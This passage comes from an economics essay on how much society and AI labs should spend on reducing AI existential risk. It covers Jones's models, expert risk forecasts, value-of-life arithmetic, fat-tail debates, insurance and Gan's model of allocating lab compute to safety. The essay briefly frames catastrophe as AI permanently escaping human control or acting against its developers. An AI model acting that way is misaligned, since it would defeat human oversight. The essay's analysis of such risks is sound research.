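In the corrected model, spending becomes worthwhile at an initial risk of about 2.4%. Someone who accepts the surveyed researchers' 5% estimate can still justify a very large budget, but the model doesn't support Jones's more striking claim that a 1% risk is enough.

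The zeros also depend on the exponential formula, which may understate how much the first dollars reduce risk. In slides from August 2025, Jones described spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of US GDP, as straightforward to justify. Over ten years that is $1 trillion, or about 100,000 lives at $10 million each. In a country of about 340 million people, the programme is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.97%. With Jones's baseline parameters, $1 trillion would lower it only to about 0.99%. To justify the spending, the first projects would have to work nearly three times as well as the formula assumes. That is quite possible if researchers do the most useful work first, which makes $100 billion a year much easier to defend than 15.8% of GDP.

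### From national income to a lab's budget

One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. The baseline of 15.8% would be about $4.9 trillion a year. Jones told Gilson he couldn't give an exact figure, but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

These sums are large even compared with the AI industry's own spending. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (2025), the economist Danial Lashkari put all AI investment at about 1% of US GDP, so a safety budget of 1% of GDP would have matched it. That budget would also be about seven times the roughly $44 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in 2025.

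A share of GDP can't be read as a share of a lab's budget. If ten labs like the invented one each spent $1.5 billion of their $25 billion R&D compute budgets on safety, the total would be $15 billion, or 0.05% of GDP. Reaching 1% of GDP, about $300 billion, would take more than their combined R&D compute budget of $250 billion. Even $100 billion would take 40% of that budget.

Much of the money could also be spent outside the AI labs. One of Jones's examples of existential risk is a person who uses AI to design a virus far deadlier than smallpox. Vaccines and early detection of outbreaks would help against that, and a government could pay for them without going through an AI lab. So society might be right to spend 1% of GDP while labs spend a fairly modest share of their R&D compute on safety. If the most useful work can only happen inside the labs, they might be right to spend a large share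 of that compute on safety while society spends less than 1% of GDP.

The model also doesn't address who pays, because it represents society as one typical person, who can't free-ride on anyone else. In practice, Chevalier warns, if rich countries pay for alignment research, others may free-ride on it. Countries that need growth more urgently might even take bigger risks when the United States slows down.

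### What the money would buy

The weakest input is how much risk a dollar removes. Governments have decades of practice in valuing life, and there are at least surveys of the risk. Jones has only assumptions about effectiveness, and his range for ξ runs from 0 to 99%.

Chevalier compares this with protecting the Earth from asteroids. In 2022 NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid, which gave engineers good evidence that the method works. AI safety has no comparable test. A lab can check whether a safeguard blocks today's misuse, but it can't observe how much that lowers the chance of a catastrophe from models nobody has built yet.

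Lashkari raises the more basic difficulty that it is unclear what counts as spending. During Covid, the cost was the economic activity people gave up. Many proposals for making AI safer would also slow AI down, so it is hard to separate safety spending from a decision to build less AI. The economist Joshua Gans goes further in *I think we will be ok*, written after the conference where Jones presented the paper. He argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow progress dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. This seems too strong, since monitoring and better security can reduce some risks without stopping development. But if Gans is largely right about superintelligence, φ is close to zero for any budget that doesn't slow AI down.

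Safety research would also struggle to absorb this much money. At the $1 million a year that each safety employee costs the invented lab, $310 billion would pay for 310,000 people, and the lab has 400. Training that many good researchers would take years. Even if the ten labs' $15 billion doubled every year, it would take more than four years to reach $310 billion, which is nearly all the time available if the danger comes in five. In Jones's formula, which leaves out this delay, a dollar spent in the first year is no less useful than one spent in the ninth, regardless of how many people already know how to do the work.

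Developers can increase safety spending faster by buying chips than by hiring people, but when chips are scarce, most of the chips for safety would have to come from capability research or from serving customers. AI systems that can do safety research would reduce the need for people and increase the need for chips. In either case, part of a sudden increase in the safety budget would go to higher salaries and chip prices instead of more research.

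Some spending could do harm, but in Jones's formula more spending never raises the risk. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, feared that spending $100 billion a year could leave the world worse off than spending nothing, because many people in the field already accuse each other of making the danger worse. The commenter added that much would depend on who makes the decisions, which is an argument for increasing the budget in steps and checking what each step achieves.

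Lashkari also asks what happens if nobody can put a probability on the risk. One approach is to judge each budget by its worst plausible outcome. If the only doubt is whether the initial risk is 0.1% or 5%, this means planning for 5% and spending more. If people also doubt whether safety work does anything, the worst case is a high risk that money can't reduce, and the best budget against that is zero. So planning for the worst case can support a huge budget or none, depending on which doubt is larger.

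Lashkari suggests climate change as a better comparison than Covid, though its trends are more predictable than AI's and its disasters more concrete. He puts current US spending on limiting climate change at roughly 0.6–1.2%, close to Jones's minimum of 1%. He also mentions AI catastrophes that wouldn't kill anyone, such as mass unemployment or a few people gaining control of the economy and politics. Jones's model gives no value to preventing these, so it may understate the case for spending.

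### Counting other people

Jones's baseline assumes that people are selfish and will pay only to save their own lives. Shulman and Thornley likewise make no appeal to the distant future in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, where they argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on catastrophic risks.

To add some altruism, Jones supposes that people also care about a future generation as large as the present one. Because its members have their whole lives ahead of them, he values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old today. This raises the best budget from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. (Jones describes the change as tripling the value of life, but tripling it in his equation gives about 27%.) In the simulations, the mean best budget rises from 8.1% to 18.4%, and the share of runs in which it is zero falls from 33% to 15%.

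A later extension of the model estimates altruism from foreign aid budgets. It lets people divide their income among consumption, AI safety and foreign aid, and uses aid spending to measure how much a country will give up to save strangers' lives. AI safety might save about 8 billion strangers at once, so including this concern raises the quick estimate from 1.8% of GDP to about 4%. This method avoids arguing about ethics, but governments give aid for many reasons besides saving lives, so aid budgets are an uncertain guide. The extension also starts from the 1.8%, which counts only one year of cost. Spread over ten years, the 4% would be about 0.4% a year.

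Altruism can also count against AI safety, because there are other ways to save strangers. Another comment on the forum post notes that the charities GiveWell recommends for their cost-effectiveness save a life for about $5,000. If they could keep doing so at a much larger scale, which they almost certainly couldn't, $100 billion would save 20 million people. To save as many in expectation, $100 billion of AI safety work would have to lower the risk to the world's 8 billion people by 0.25 percentage points. Americans who value only their own lives, at $10 million each, would find the same spending worthwhile if it lowered the risk by just 0.003 points. The gap shows why a donor and a finance ministry can reach different answers from the same evidence.

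### Whether to build AI at all

The 2025 paper assumes that AI will arrive and covers only how much to spend on making it safer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) had asked whether society should use AI at all. In that model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of use carries a fixed risk of extinction. Using AI for *T* years multiplies consumption by *e^(0.1T)*, and humanity survives with probability *e^(−δT)*, where δ is now the yearly risk.

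Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

*v(c) ≤ g/δ*

where *g* is the growth rate and *v(c)* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 in the United States today. If the risk is 1% a year, *g/δ* is 10, so society should keep using AI until *v* has risen from 6 to 10.

How long that takes depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling adds the same amount, *v* rises slowly. Society should then use AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times as rich, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to get there. If doubling consumption instead cuts the value of the next dollar to a quarter, as in the 2025 paper, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the risk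 is 2% a year, *g/δ* falls to 5, which is below the starting value of *v*, 6, and society shouldn't use AI at all under either assumption.

This model counts the income lost by slowing down, which the 2025 model leaves out. If AI raised growth from 2% to 10% a year, a one-year pause would leave income about 7% lower in every later year of the boom. That is close to the average safety budget in Jones's simulations, 8.1% of GDP. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), however, Jones argues that the benefits will probably arrive slowly, because growth depends on many tasks that AI can't yet do, while harm can come quickly. If so, a pause in the next few years would reduce income by much less than 7%.

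The case for caution weakens if AI also saves lives. In the August 2025 slides, Jones reports that even quite risk-averse people would accept a 25% chance of extinction if AI halved death rates, because people care about their total risk of dying, whether from AI or from a disease such as cancer. If a safety programme delayed cures, the deaths of people waiting for them would count as harm from the programme, but the 2025 model leaves those deaths out.

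## Putting a value on a rare catastrophe

All these models need an estimate of the expected loss. For common accidents, past cases show how likely a loss is and how large it tends to be. There has never been an AI catastrophe, so the probability has to come from people's judgement, and the size of the loss from what people pay to avoid much smaller dangers.

### How likely experts think it is

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which was raised by some very high answers, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). More than two years later, an audience at Harvard answered nearly the same question before a public event on the subject,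 with a median between 40% and 60%. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

Individual estimates range from below 0.01% to 99.9%, the figures *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists for the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has given a 10–25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale ...", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). His estimate covers a broader event that includes disasters humanity survives, so someone could agree with him and still think extinction very unlikely.

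The most useful recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. They did this for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, which already looks unlikely, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant. In the rapid-progress scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. The table gives the median estimates and the yearly risks they imply if the danger is spread evenly across the years.

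| By the end of | Slow progress | Per year | Rapid progress | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1 in 5,600 | 1% | 1 in 450 |
| 2050 | 1% | 1 in 2,400 | 5% | 1 in 480 |
| 2100 | 2% | 1 in 3,700 | 10% | 1 in 710 |

The 5% from the 2023 survey is harder to use because the question had no deadline. It works out to about 1 in 200 a year if spread over ten years, and about 1 in 1,500 a year if spread over 75.

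It is unclear whose estimates deserve the most weight. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, so skill at building AI may not make someone good at judging its dangers. But people who study those ideas closely may do so because they were already worried. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records on other questions, are often sceptical. They made up nine of the 11 sceptics in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a 2023 project that brought sceptical and worried forecasters together. But their records come mostly from questions that were settled within a few years, and may not show how well they can judge an unprecedented event.

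Many estimates also combine several guesses. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord reached his estimate of a 10% risk over a century by multiplying together a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrived. Someone who now considers human-level AI almost certain by then, but otherwise agrees with Ord, would put the risk at about 20%.

### What a tenfold disagreement does to a budget

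If two people's estimates of the probability differ tenfold, so do their estimates of the most that removing the whole risk could be worth. They may disagree much less about the best budget, because the first dollars spent on safety usually remove the most risk. The table shows the best budget for society for the earlier example of a $10 trillion catastrophe, under two assumptions about what safety spending achieves.

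| Chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe | Expected loss | Best budget if every $1 billion halves the remaining risk | Best budget if $1 billion halves the risk, $2 billion cuts it to a third, and so on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1 billion | nothing | nothing |
| 0.1% | $10 billion | $2.8 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion | $6.1 billion | $9 billion |
| 10% | $1 trillion | $9.4 billion | $30.6 billion |

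Raising the estimated risk from 1% to 10% increases the best budget by about half in one column and more than triples it in the other. Raising it from 0.01% to 0.1% takes the best budget from nothing to more than $2 billion. So a tenfold disagreement about the risk matters most near the point where spending first becomes worthwhile. Above that point, people who disagree about the risk might still agree that a very small budget should grow.

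### From one life to everyone's

The $10 million value of a statistical life is estimated from how people value small changes in risk. As Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, researchers either ask people what they would pay to lower their chance of dying this year, often by about 1 in 10,000, or infer the amount from their behaviour. US agencies rely mainly on the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. Even for these ordinary risks, the US Department of Transportation's range for 2021 was about $7 million to $16.5 million.

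A large risk is different because people run out of money. Suppose a person consumes $56,000 a year and, as in the Jones model, doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by three-quarters. The table compares the standard calculation with the most this person would give up.

| Risk removed | Risk × $10 million | Most the person would pay in one year | Most the person would pay over ten years |
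|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $980 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $36,000 | $85,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $53,000 | $360,000 |

The standard value works well for a programme that lowers everyone's risk slightly, and badly for one that claims to remove a 10% risk.

It also leaves out the value of civilisation surviving. Someone who buys a smoke alarm can assume that their children, friends and country will carry on whatever happens. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that society needs a similar value for civilisation itself. He put the ordinary value of a life at roughly 100 times a year's consumption per person and used 1,000 times as an example for civilisation, but he had no way to measure the second figure.

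Counting future people could raise the loss much further. If a catastrophe would prevent the lives of a thousand times as many people as are alive now, and each counts equally, the loss is about a thousand times as large. Many people deny that failing to create a future person is a loss. Shulman and Thornley also argue that treating it as an overwhelming loss would commit governments to extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. For example, governments might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, which voters wouldn't accept.

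Most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe would go to people who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley estimate that Americans alive in 2025 would get about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035.

### When the worst cases dominate

The analysis so far treats every catastrophe as the same size. But an AI disaster could kill anywhere from ten people to everyone, and the rarest outcomes can make up most of the expected loss.

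Suppose there is a 1% chance of a $1 trillion loss, and each tenfold increase in the loss makes it one-fifth as likely. The expected losses are then $10 billion, $20 billion, $40 billion, $80 billion and so on, and their total grows without limit. If each tenfold increase made the loss one-twentieth as likely instead, the expected losses would be $10 billion, $5 billion, $2.5 billion and so on, and their total would never exceed $20 billion. Statisticians call the first pattern a fat tail. Someone could tell the two patterns apart from data only after observing several of the largest disasters.

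Weitzman's "dismal theorem" shows how a fat tail can arise even when the underlying risk looks well behaved:

1. Nobody knows how widely possible outcomes are spread, so people estimate the spread from limited data.
2. The true spread may be much larger than it looks, and allowing for this makes extreme outcomes more likely.
3. As outcomes get worse, their probability falls fairly slowly, while the value of an extra dollar to the impoverished survivors rises very quickly.
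4. The expected value of that extra dollar is therefore infinite, and society should give up almost anything now to have a little more then.

Weitzman avoids the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. This minimum depends on the value placed on civilisation. If civilisation is valued at 100 times yearly consumption, the calculation has to include losses of up to 99% of consumption, and at 1,000 times, up to 99.9%. The answer is then finite but depends heavily on a number nobody knows. In the example above, stopping at losses of $1,000 trillion gives an expected loss of $150 billion. Going one step further, to $10,000 trillion, more than doubles the expected loss, to $310 billion.

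In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, the economist William Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions, including that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. A society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of impact, which no real society would do.

Nordhaus also estimated how fat the tail is. In a simplified version, he assumes the probability of consumption falling to a very low level *c* is proportional to *c^k*, and the value of an extra unit there is proportional to *c^(−α)*. The expected value is finite if α is less than *k* + 1. He estimated *k* at about 2.3 to 4.5, using output declines in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and a second dataset on consumption disasters. If *k* is 3, α has to be at least 4 for the theorem to apply, while the Jones model uses 2. This is decent evidence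 about wars and economic collapses, but the data include no disaster that left nobody alive, so they can't establish how fat the tail is for AI.

The more useful reply for setting a budget is that the theorem doesn't include the effect of any policy. An enormous expected loss justifies enormous spending only if the spending makes the worst outcomes less likely or less harmful. If nothing can stop the worst asteroids, they shouldn't affect how much a government spends on asteroid defence. Likewise, if AI safety work could prevent only the $1 trillion and $10 trillion losses in the example, it could save at most $30 billion of the $150 billion.

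Nordhaus concluded that climate change probably didn't meet the theorem's conditions, but listed "robotic enslavement" among other extreme events that deserve attention. Dethier argues that Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities should count in a political decision. The same is probably true of many arguments about AI. A government can decide to plan only for dangers it can roughly measure, but that is a choice about how much caution it wants, which it can't settle by collecting more data.

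### A break-even calculation

A government can avoid some of these difficulties by asking how likely a catastrophe would have to be to justify a given programme. Suppose the United States spends $10 billion a year on safety and this removes a tenth of the risk that AI kills everyone in the country that year.

There are about 340 million Americans. At $10 million each, their lives are worth $3,400 trillion, so cutting a yearly risk *p* of them all dying by a tenth is worth *p* × $340 trillion a year. A programme that does this for $10 billion a year is worth its cost if *p* is above about 1 in 34,000. It would cost each American about $29 a year, which is small enough for the standard value of a life to apply.

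The break-even risk depends just as much on what the programme achieves and how many people the catastrophe would kill:

| Share of the risk removed | Catastrophe kills every American | Catastrophe kills a tenth of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 34,000 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 1% | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 340 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 340 | 1 in 34 |

The experts' rapid-progress forecasts imply yearly risks of between 1 in 450 and 1 in 710. If the catastrophe killed only a tenth of Americans, a programme that removed a tenth of the risk would clearly be worth $10 billion a year, while one that removed a hundredth would be worth slightly less than it cost. With slow progress, the first programme would be worth its cost on the forecast for 2050 but not on those for 2030 or 2100. The case for spending $10 billion a year is therefore strong if the money removes a tenth of the risk and doubtful if it removes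 much less, but nobody has measured how much it would remove.

Valuing every life in the world at the same $10 million would lower the first figure in the table from 1 in 34,000 to about 1 in 800,000. US agencies don't normally count foreign lives in full, but other countries could share the cost. Shulman and Thornley point out that some programmes too expensive for one country would be worthwhile for a group of countries.

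### An argument for any precaution?

Critics can object that this arithmetic justifies almost anything. Removing a one-in-a-billion yearly risk to every American would be worth $3.4 million a year, so anyone could ask for that amount to prevent each such danger they can imagine.

One answer is that with a made-up danger, there is no more reason to think the precaution would help than to think it would make things worse. The probabilities for AI are also far larger than one in a billion, so the case doesn't rest on multiplying a tiny number by a huge one. LeCun's estimate is an exception. A risk of 0.01% spread over 75 years is about 1 in 750,000 a year, and removing a tenth of it would be worth about $450 million a year. That is a lot of money for a danger LeCun considers negligible, so the objection partly holds here.

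If a precaution delays cures, the resulting deaths also count against it. 1,000 American deaths a year would be valued at $10 billion, the same as the cost of the programme.

Precautions also compete with each other. Even if a thousand programmes of $10 billion a year each passed the test alone, together they would cost $10 trillion a year, about a third of US national income. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show why a society shouldn't necessarily buy them all. In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve future consumption unless society prevents them. Preventing either one is worth 40% of consumption and costs 35%, so each is worthwhile on its own. But preventing both is worth only 60%, because giving up more is much more painful for people who have already given up a large part of their income. Once society has paid to prevent one, preventing the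 other is worth only 33% of what remains, less than its cost of 35%, so society should prevent just one.

The threat of other catastrophes can also make preventing one more valuable. If it were the only threat, preventing it would be worth 33% of consumption instead of 40%, because people would be richer in the future and would miss the lost consumption less.

Martin and Pindyck then apply their method to rough figures for seven threats, including a deadly virus, nuclear terrorism and climate change. With moderate aversion to risk, society should prevent five of them but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With stronger aversion, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Preventing all seven would be better than preventing none, but not the best choice in either case.

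The list doesn't include AI. For a $10 billion programme, which is about 0.03% of US national income, the interaction between efforts to prevent different catastrophes hardly matters, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works. The interaction matters a great deal for budgets like the 15.8% of GDP in the Jones model, because a country that spent that much on AI safety would have less left for preventing pandemics and nuclear war.

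### The ordinary cost-benefit case

Shulman and Thornley answer the objection with the test that governments already apply to road safety and pollution. They start from Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85% per decade. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. An average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

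They propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and, in their judgement, lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Even with each life valued at $7 million and the total discounted by 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion. With less cautious assumptions, including a 0.5-point reduction in risk, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

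The case is weaker if officials value years of healthy life instead of lives. At $100,000 a year, the cautious estimate of the benefit is $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, a figure US health researchers often cite, the benefit is half that, which is less than the cost.

The package also has little to do with AI in particular. Of the roughly $320 billion they itemise, up to $10 billion (about 3%) goes to AI safety and governance, and most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics. On their cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by about 1 in 65,000. Spending $10 billion every year would have to lower that risk by about 1 in 6,500. This requirement is about five times as strict as the one in the break-even calculation above, mainly because they discount the benefits and use a lower value of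 life.

For pandemics, they have a second argument that doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad occurs about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than their pandemic measures would cost.

AI safety has no comparable record, but smaller accidents are easier to forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The experts' figure is about 4% a year, which makes the expected loss $4 billion a year if the damage is $100 billion. If the event only just reaches 50 deaths, the loss is $500 million and the expected loss is about $20 million a year. The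 expected loss can therefore vary by a factor of 200 with the size of the accident, even when forecasters think an accident is likely.

### What insurers reveal

Insurers, unlike people answering surveys, have their own money at stake, but their prices contain almost no information about losses above a policy's limit. Every policy has such a limit, and the premium covers only the claims the insurer expects to pay within it, plus the insurer's costs and profit.

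Suppose an insurer covers a lab for up to $500 million a year and charges a $10 million premium. The insurer would pay at most $500 million after the $10 trillion catastrophe described earlier, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of it adds only $500,000 to expected claims. That is 5% of the premium, well within the uncertainty about ordinary claims. A catastrophe that killed everyone would add nothing to expected claims, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

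In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. They may have been worried about many customers making claims at once, even if they didn't expect large losses overall. Insurers depend on most customers not having an accident in the same year, but many companies use the same few AI models, so one fault could affect many of them.

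For example, suppose 10,000 companies each have a 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. Their insurer expects $10 million of claims a year. If the accidents are independent, it rarely pays more than about $20 million. If they all come from one flaw in a shared model, it pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in the year the flaw appears. An insurer with $1 billion to pay claims could safely cover the independent accidents but not the shared flaw, although the expected loss is the same.

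## Where extra safety compute should come from, and when to spend it

A lab that has set a safety budget still has to take the chips from customers or from capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan models which source involves the smaller sacrifice and whether the lab should use the compute early or late.

### Speed, danger and safety knowledge

The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it beats top human experts at virtually all mental work. It follows one lab, whose compute doubles every six months. In the reference case, the lab gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and the period lasts 18 months.

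Capability, *F*, runs from 0 to 1 and grows at the rate

*dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)*

Here *K* is total compute, *x* is the share that goes to capability research, and *φ(F)* measures how much a model of capability *F* speeds up that research. Speed scales with the square root of research compute, so halving that compute cuts speed to about 71% of what it was. At that speed, 18 months of work would take about 25 months. But a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages, so halving the research share delays the end of the period by only 4.1 months.

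The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its hazard has two parts. State hazard builds up with every month that a model of a given capability is in use, because the model has more chances to act against its developers. Step hazard comes from training a more capable model, and depends on how far capability advances rather than how fast. Safety knowledge, *S*, lowers both:

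*hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)*

where *h* is the state hazard per month and *k* the step hazard per unit of capability. At the usual 5% share, a month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, since staff also learn from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so going from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

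Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level, but it also means more months of state hazard at each level. Gan looks for the split of compute that makes a catastrophe least likely within two limits. In the main case, customers can lose at most 11.5% of the service they would have received during the takeoff period. And no level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late, in case a rival catches up.

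The service limit determines how much compute customers can give up. Gan assumes the value of their service rises with the square root of their compute. Cutting their share from 45% to 35.2% lowers that value by 11.5%, because √(35.2/45) is 0.885. Safety's share can then rise from 5% to 14.8% without slowing capability research.

### Customers or capability research

A lab can take extra safety compute from customers without delaying new capabilities. If it takes the compute from capability research instead, customers keep their share but wait longer for better models. They also wait longer for the end of the takeoff period, when the lab no longer needs capability research and can give those chips to customers.

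The cost of that delay depends on how many of the freed chips customers can use. The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point of compute into safety when safety already has 14.8%. Cumulative hazard is the hazard added up over the whole period, and a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39.

| Where the extra point comes from | Cumulative hazard removed | Services lost | Hazard removed per 1% of services |
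|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 1.3% | 0.026 |
| Research, if customers can later use 95% of compute | 0.041 | 2.1% | 0.019 |
| Research, if customers can later use only 45% | 0.041 | 1.2% | 0.035 |

Taking compute from capability research removes 25% more hazard than taking it from customers, because the delay gives all safety knowledge more time to build up. But if customers could use nearly all the chips after the takeoff period, they would lose more from the delay than from giving up compute now. The two sources are equally good when customers' share after the takeoff period is 63.5%. Extra safety compute should come from customers if their share is higher than that, and from capability research as well if it is lower.

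This threshold moves a lot when the assumptions change:

| Change from the main case | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
| Customers can lose 34.5% of services | 106.5% |
| Three quarters of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 75.2% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
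| The value of services rises with the fourth root of compute | 239.9% |
| The takeoff period lasts 36 months | 60.9% |

Safety keeps 5% of compute after the takeoff period, so customers can never have more than 95%. If the threshold is above 95%, the extra safety compute should come from capability research, however many chips customers could use. The threshold is that high when research starts with more than 64% of compute, because taking a percentage point from a large share causes less delay. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, which Gan cites, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and some safety work, but it suggests that the main case's answer may be wrong for at least one large lab.

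The value of services is also uncertain. Gan mentions estimates of how demand for language models responds to price, which imply that extra service loses value much faster than under the square-root assumption. That would favour taking compute from research. The 63.5% is therefore too sensitive to assumptions to use as a rule, though the reasoning behind it is useful: slowing research does customers little harm if they couldn't use the freed chips anyway.

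### The safety shares that result

The table gives the best rules Gan found when customers provide all the extra safety compute and lose 11.5% of services. The last two columns are based on different assumptions about how dangerous the takeoff period would be at full speed.

| Rule | Safety's share of all compute | Risk, if 75% at full speed | Risk, if 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% | 25% |
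| Constant share | 14.8% | 58% | 16% |
| One change of share | 25.8%, then 5% | 52% | 14% |
| Up to eleven changes | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | 51% | 14% |

The constant rule raises safety's share of R&D compute from 9% to 23%. The rule with one change raises it to 34% for about the first 12 months, then returns it to 9% for the last six.

Because the lab has far fewer chips in those first 12 months, the second rule uses slightly less safety compute in total than the constant one, yet leaves a lower risk. Two labs could therefore report the same average safety share but face quite different risks because they used the compute at different times.

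If the lab can also cut capability research, the 51% falls by less than one percentage point, even if customers can't use any of the freed chips. Research cuts help more when customers can give up more. With a service limit of 69.1%, and customers able to use all the freed chips later, the best rule leaves a 30% risk without research cuts and 21% with them.

These results depend on assumed risks and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, along with a judgement that strict safety regulation would cut the risk to 40%. Gan treats that regulation as a 12-month pause and infers from it how productive safety research must be. If the pause would cut the risk only to 50%, the best customer-funded rule leaves a 58% risk instead of 51%. If it would cut the risk to 30%, the rule leaves 43%. The estimate of what safety compute achieves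 therefore depends on a guess about what a year of safety work achieves, and the Jones model has the same weakness.

### Why early safety work does more

In the reference case, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when capability rises fastest. Knowledge gained in the first month lowers nearly all of that danger, while knowledge gained in the last month comes too late to reduce most of it.

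Customers also lose less service when the lab spends compute on safety early. The lab has fewer chips at the start and its models are weaker, so a tenth of its compute provides much less service than it will a year later. Together, these effects mean that the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should fall by at least 10% a month for as long as the lab is free to adjust both shares.

Better models might make safety research more productive, which is a reason to wait. In Gan's model, waiting makes sense only if productivity grows by more than 5.5% a month, more than tripling over the whole period. Even that growth might not justify waiting, because earlier dangers would go unaddressed.

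The advantage of starting early comes partly from an odd assumption that safety learning depends on the share of compute it gets, not the amount. Under this assumption, 5% of a small stock of chips produces as much learning as 5% of a stock eight times as large. If learning also grew with the amount of compute, the case for spending early would be weaker, although knowledge gained early would still protect more of what follows.

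### Why growth models point the other way

Economists who study longer periods have reached the opposite conclusion about timing. Jones (2016) modelled a society that divides its researchers between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019) extended his model to dangers that threaten everyone at once, with a yearly risk that rises with total consumption and falls with total spending on safety.

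As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them, but staying alive matters as much as ever. *The A.I. Dilemma* values a year of life at 6 times annual consumption. If doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter, it also raises the value of a year of life to 13 times annual consumption. A richer society is therefore willing to give up a larger share of its income for safety, even if it cares nothing about future generations.

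How far this goes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. In the simplest case, where consumption raises risk as strongly as safety spending lowers it, the shares of workers and scientists working to increase consumption shrink towards zero if doubling consumption more than halves the value of the next dollar. If consumption raises risk somewhat more strongly than safety spending lowers it, risk may rise at first and fall later. Aschenbrenner describes this as a possible "time of perils", when a society can build dangerous technology but isn't yet rich enough to want to spend much on safety.

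Gan gives three reasons for the different answer:

- The limit on lost services gives a unit of service the same weight at every date, so customers don't come to care less about extra service as they get more of it.
- The danger ends with the takeoff period, so there is less and less left to protect against.
- Safety learning depends on the share of compute rather than the amount.

The two conclusions are also compatible because they cover different timescales. A country could raise its safety spending over several decades as it grows richer, and its labs could still do most of their extra safety work in the first year of an 18-month takeoff.

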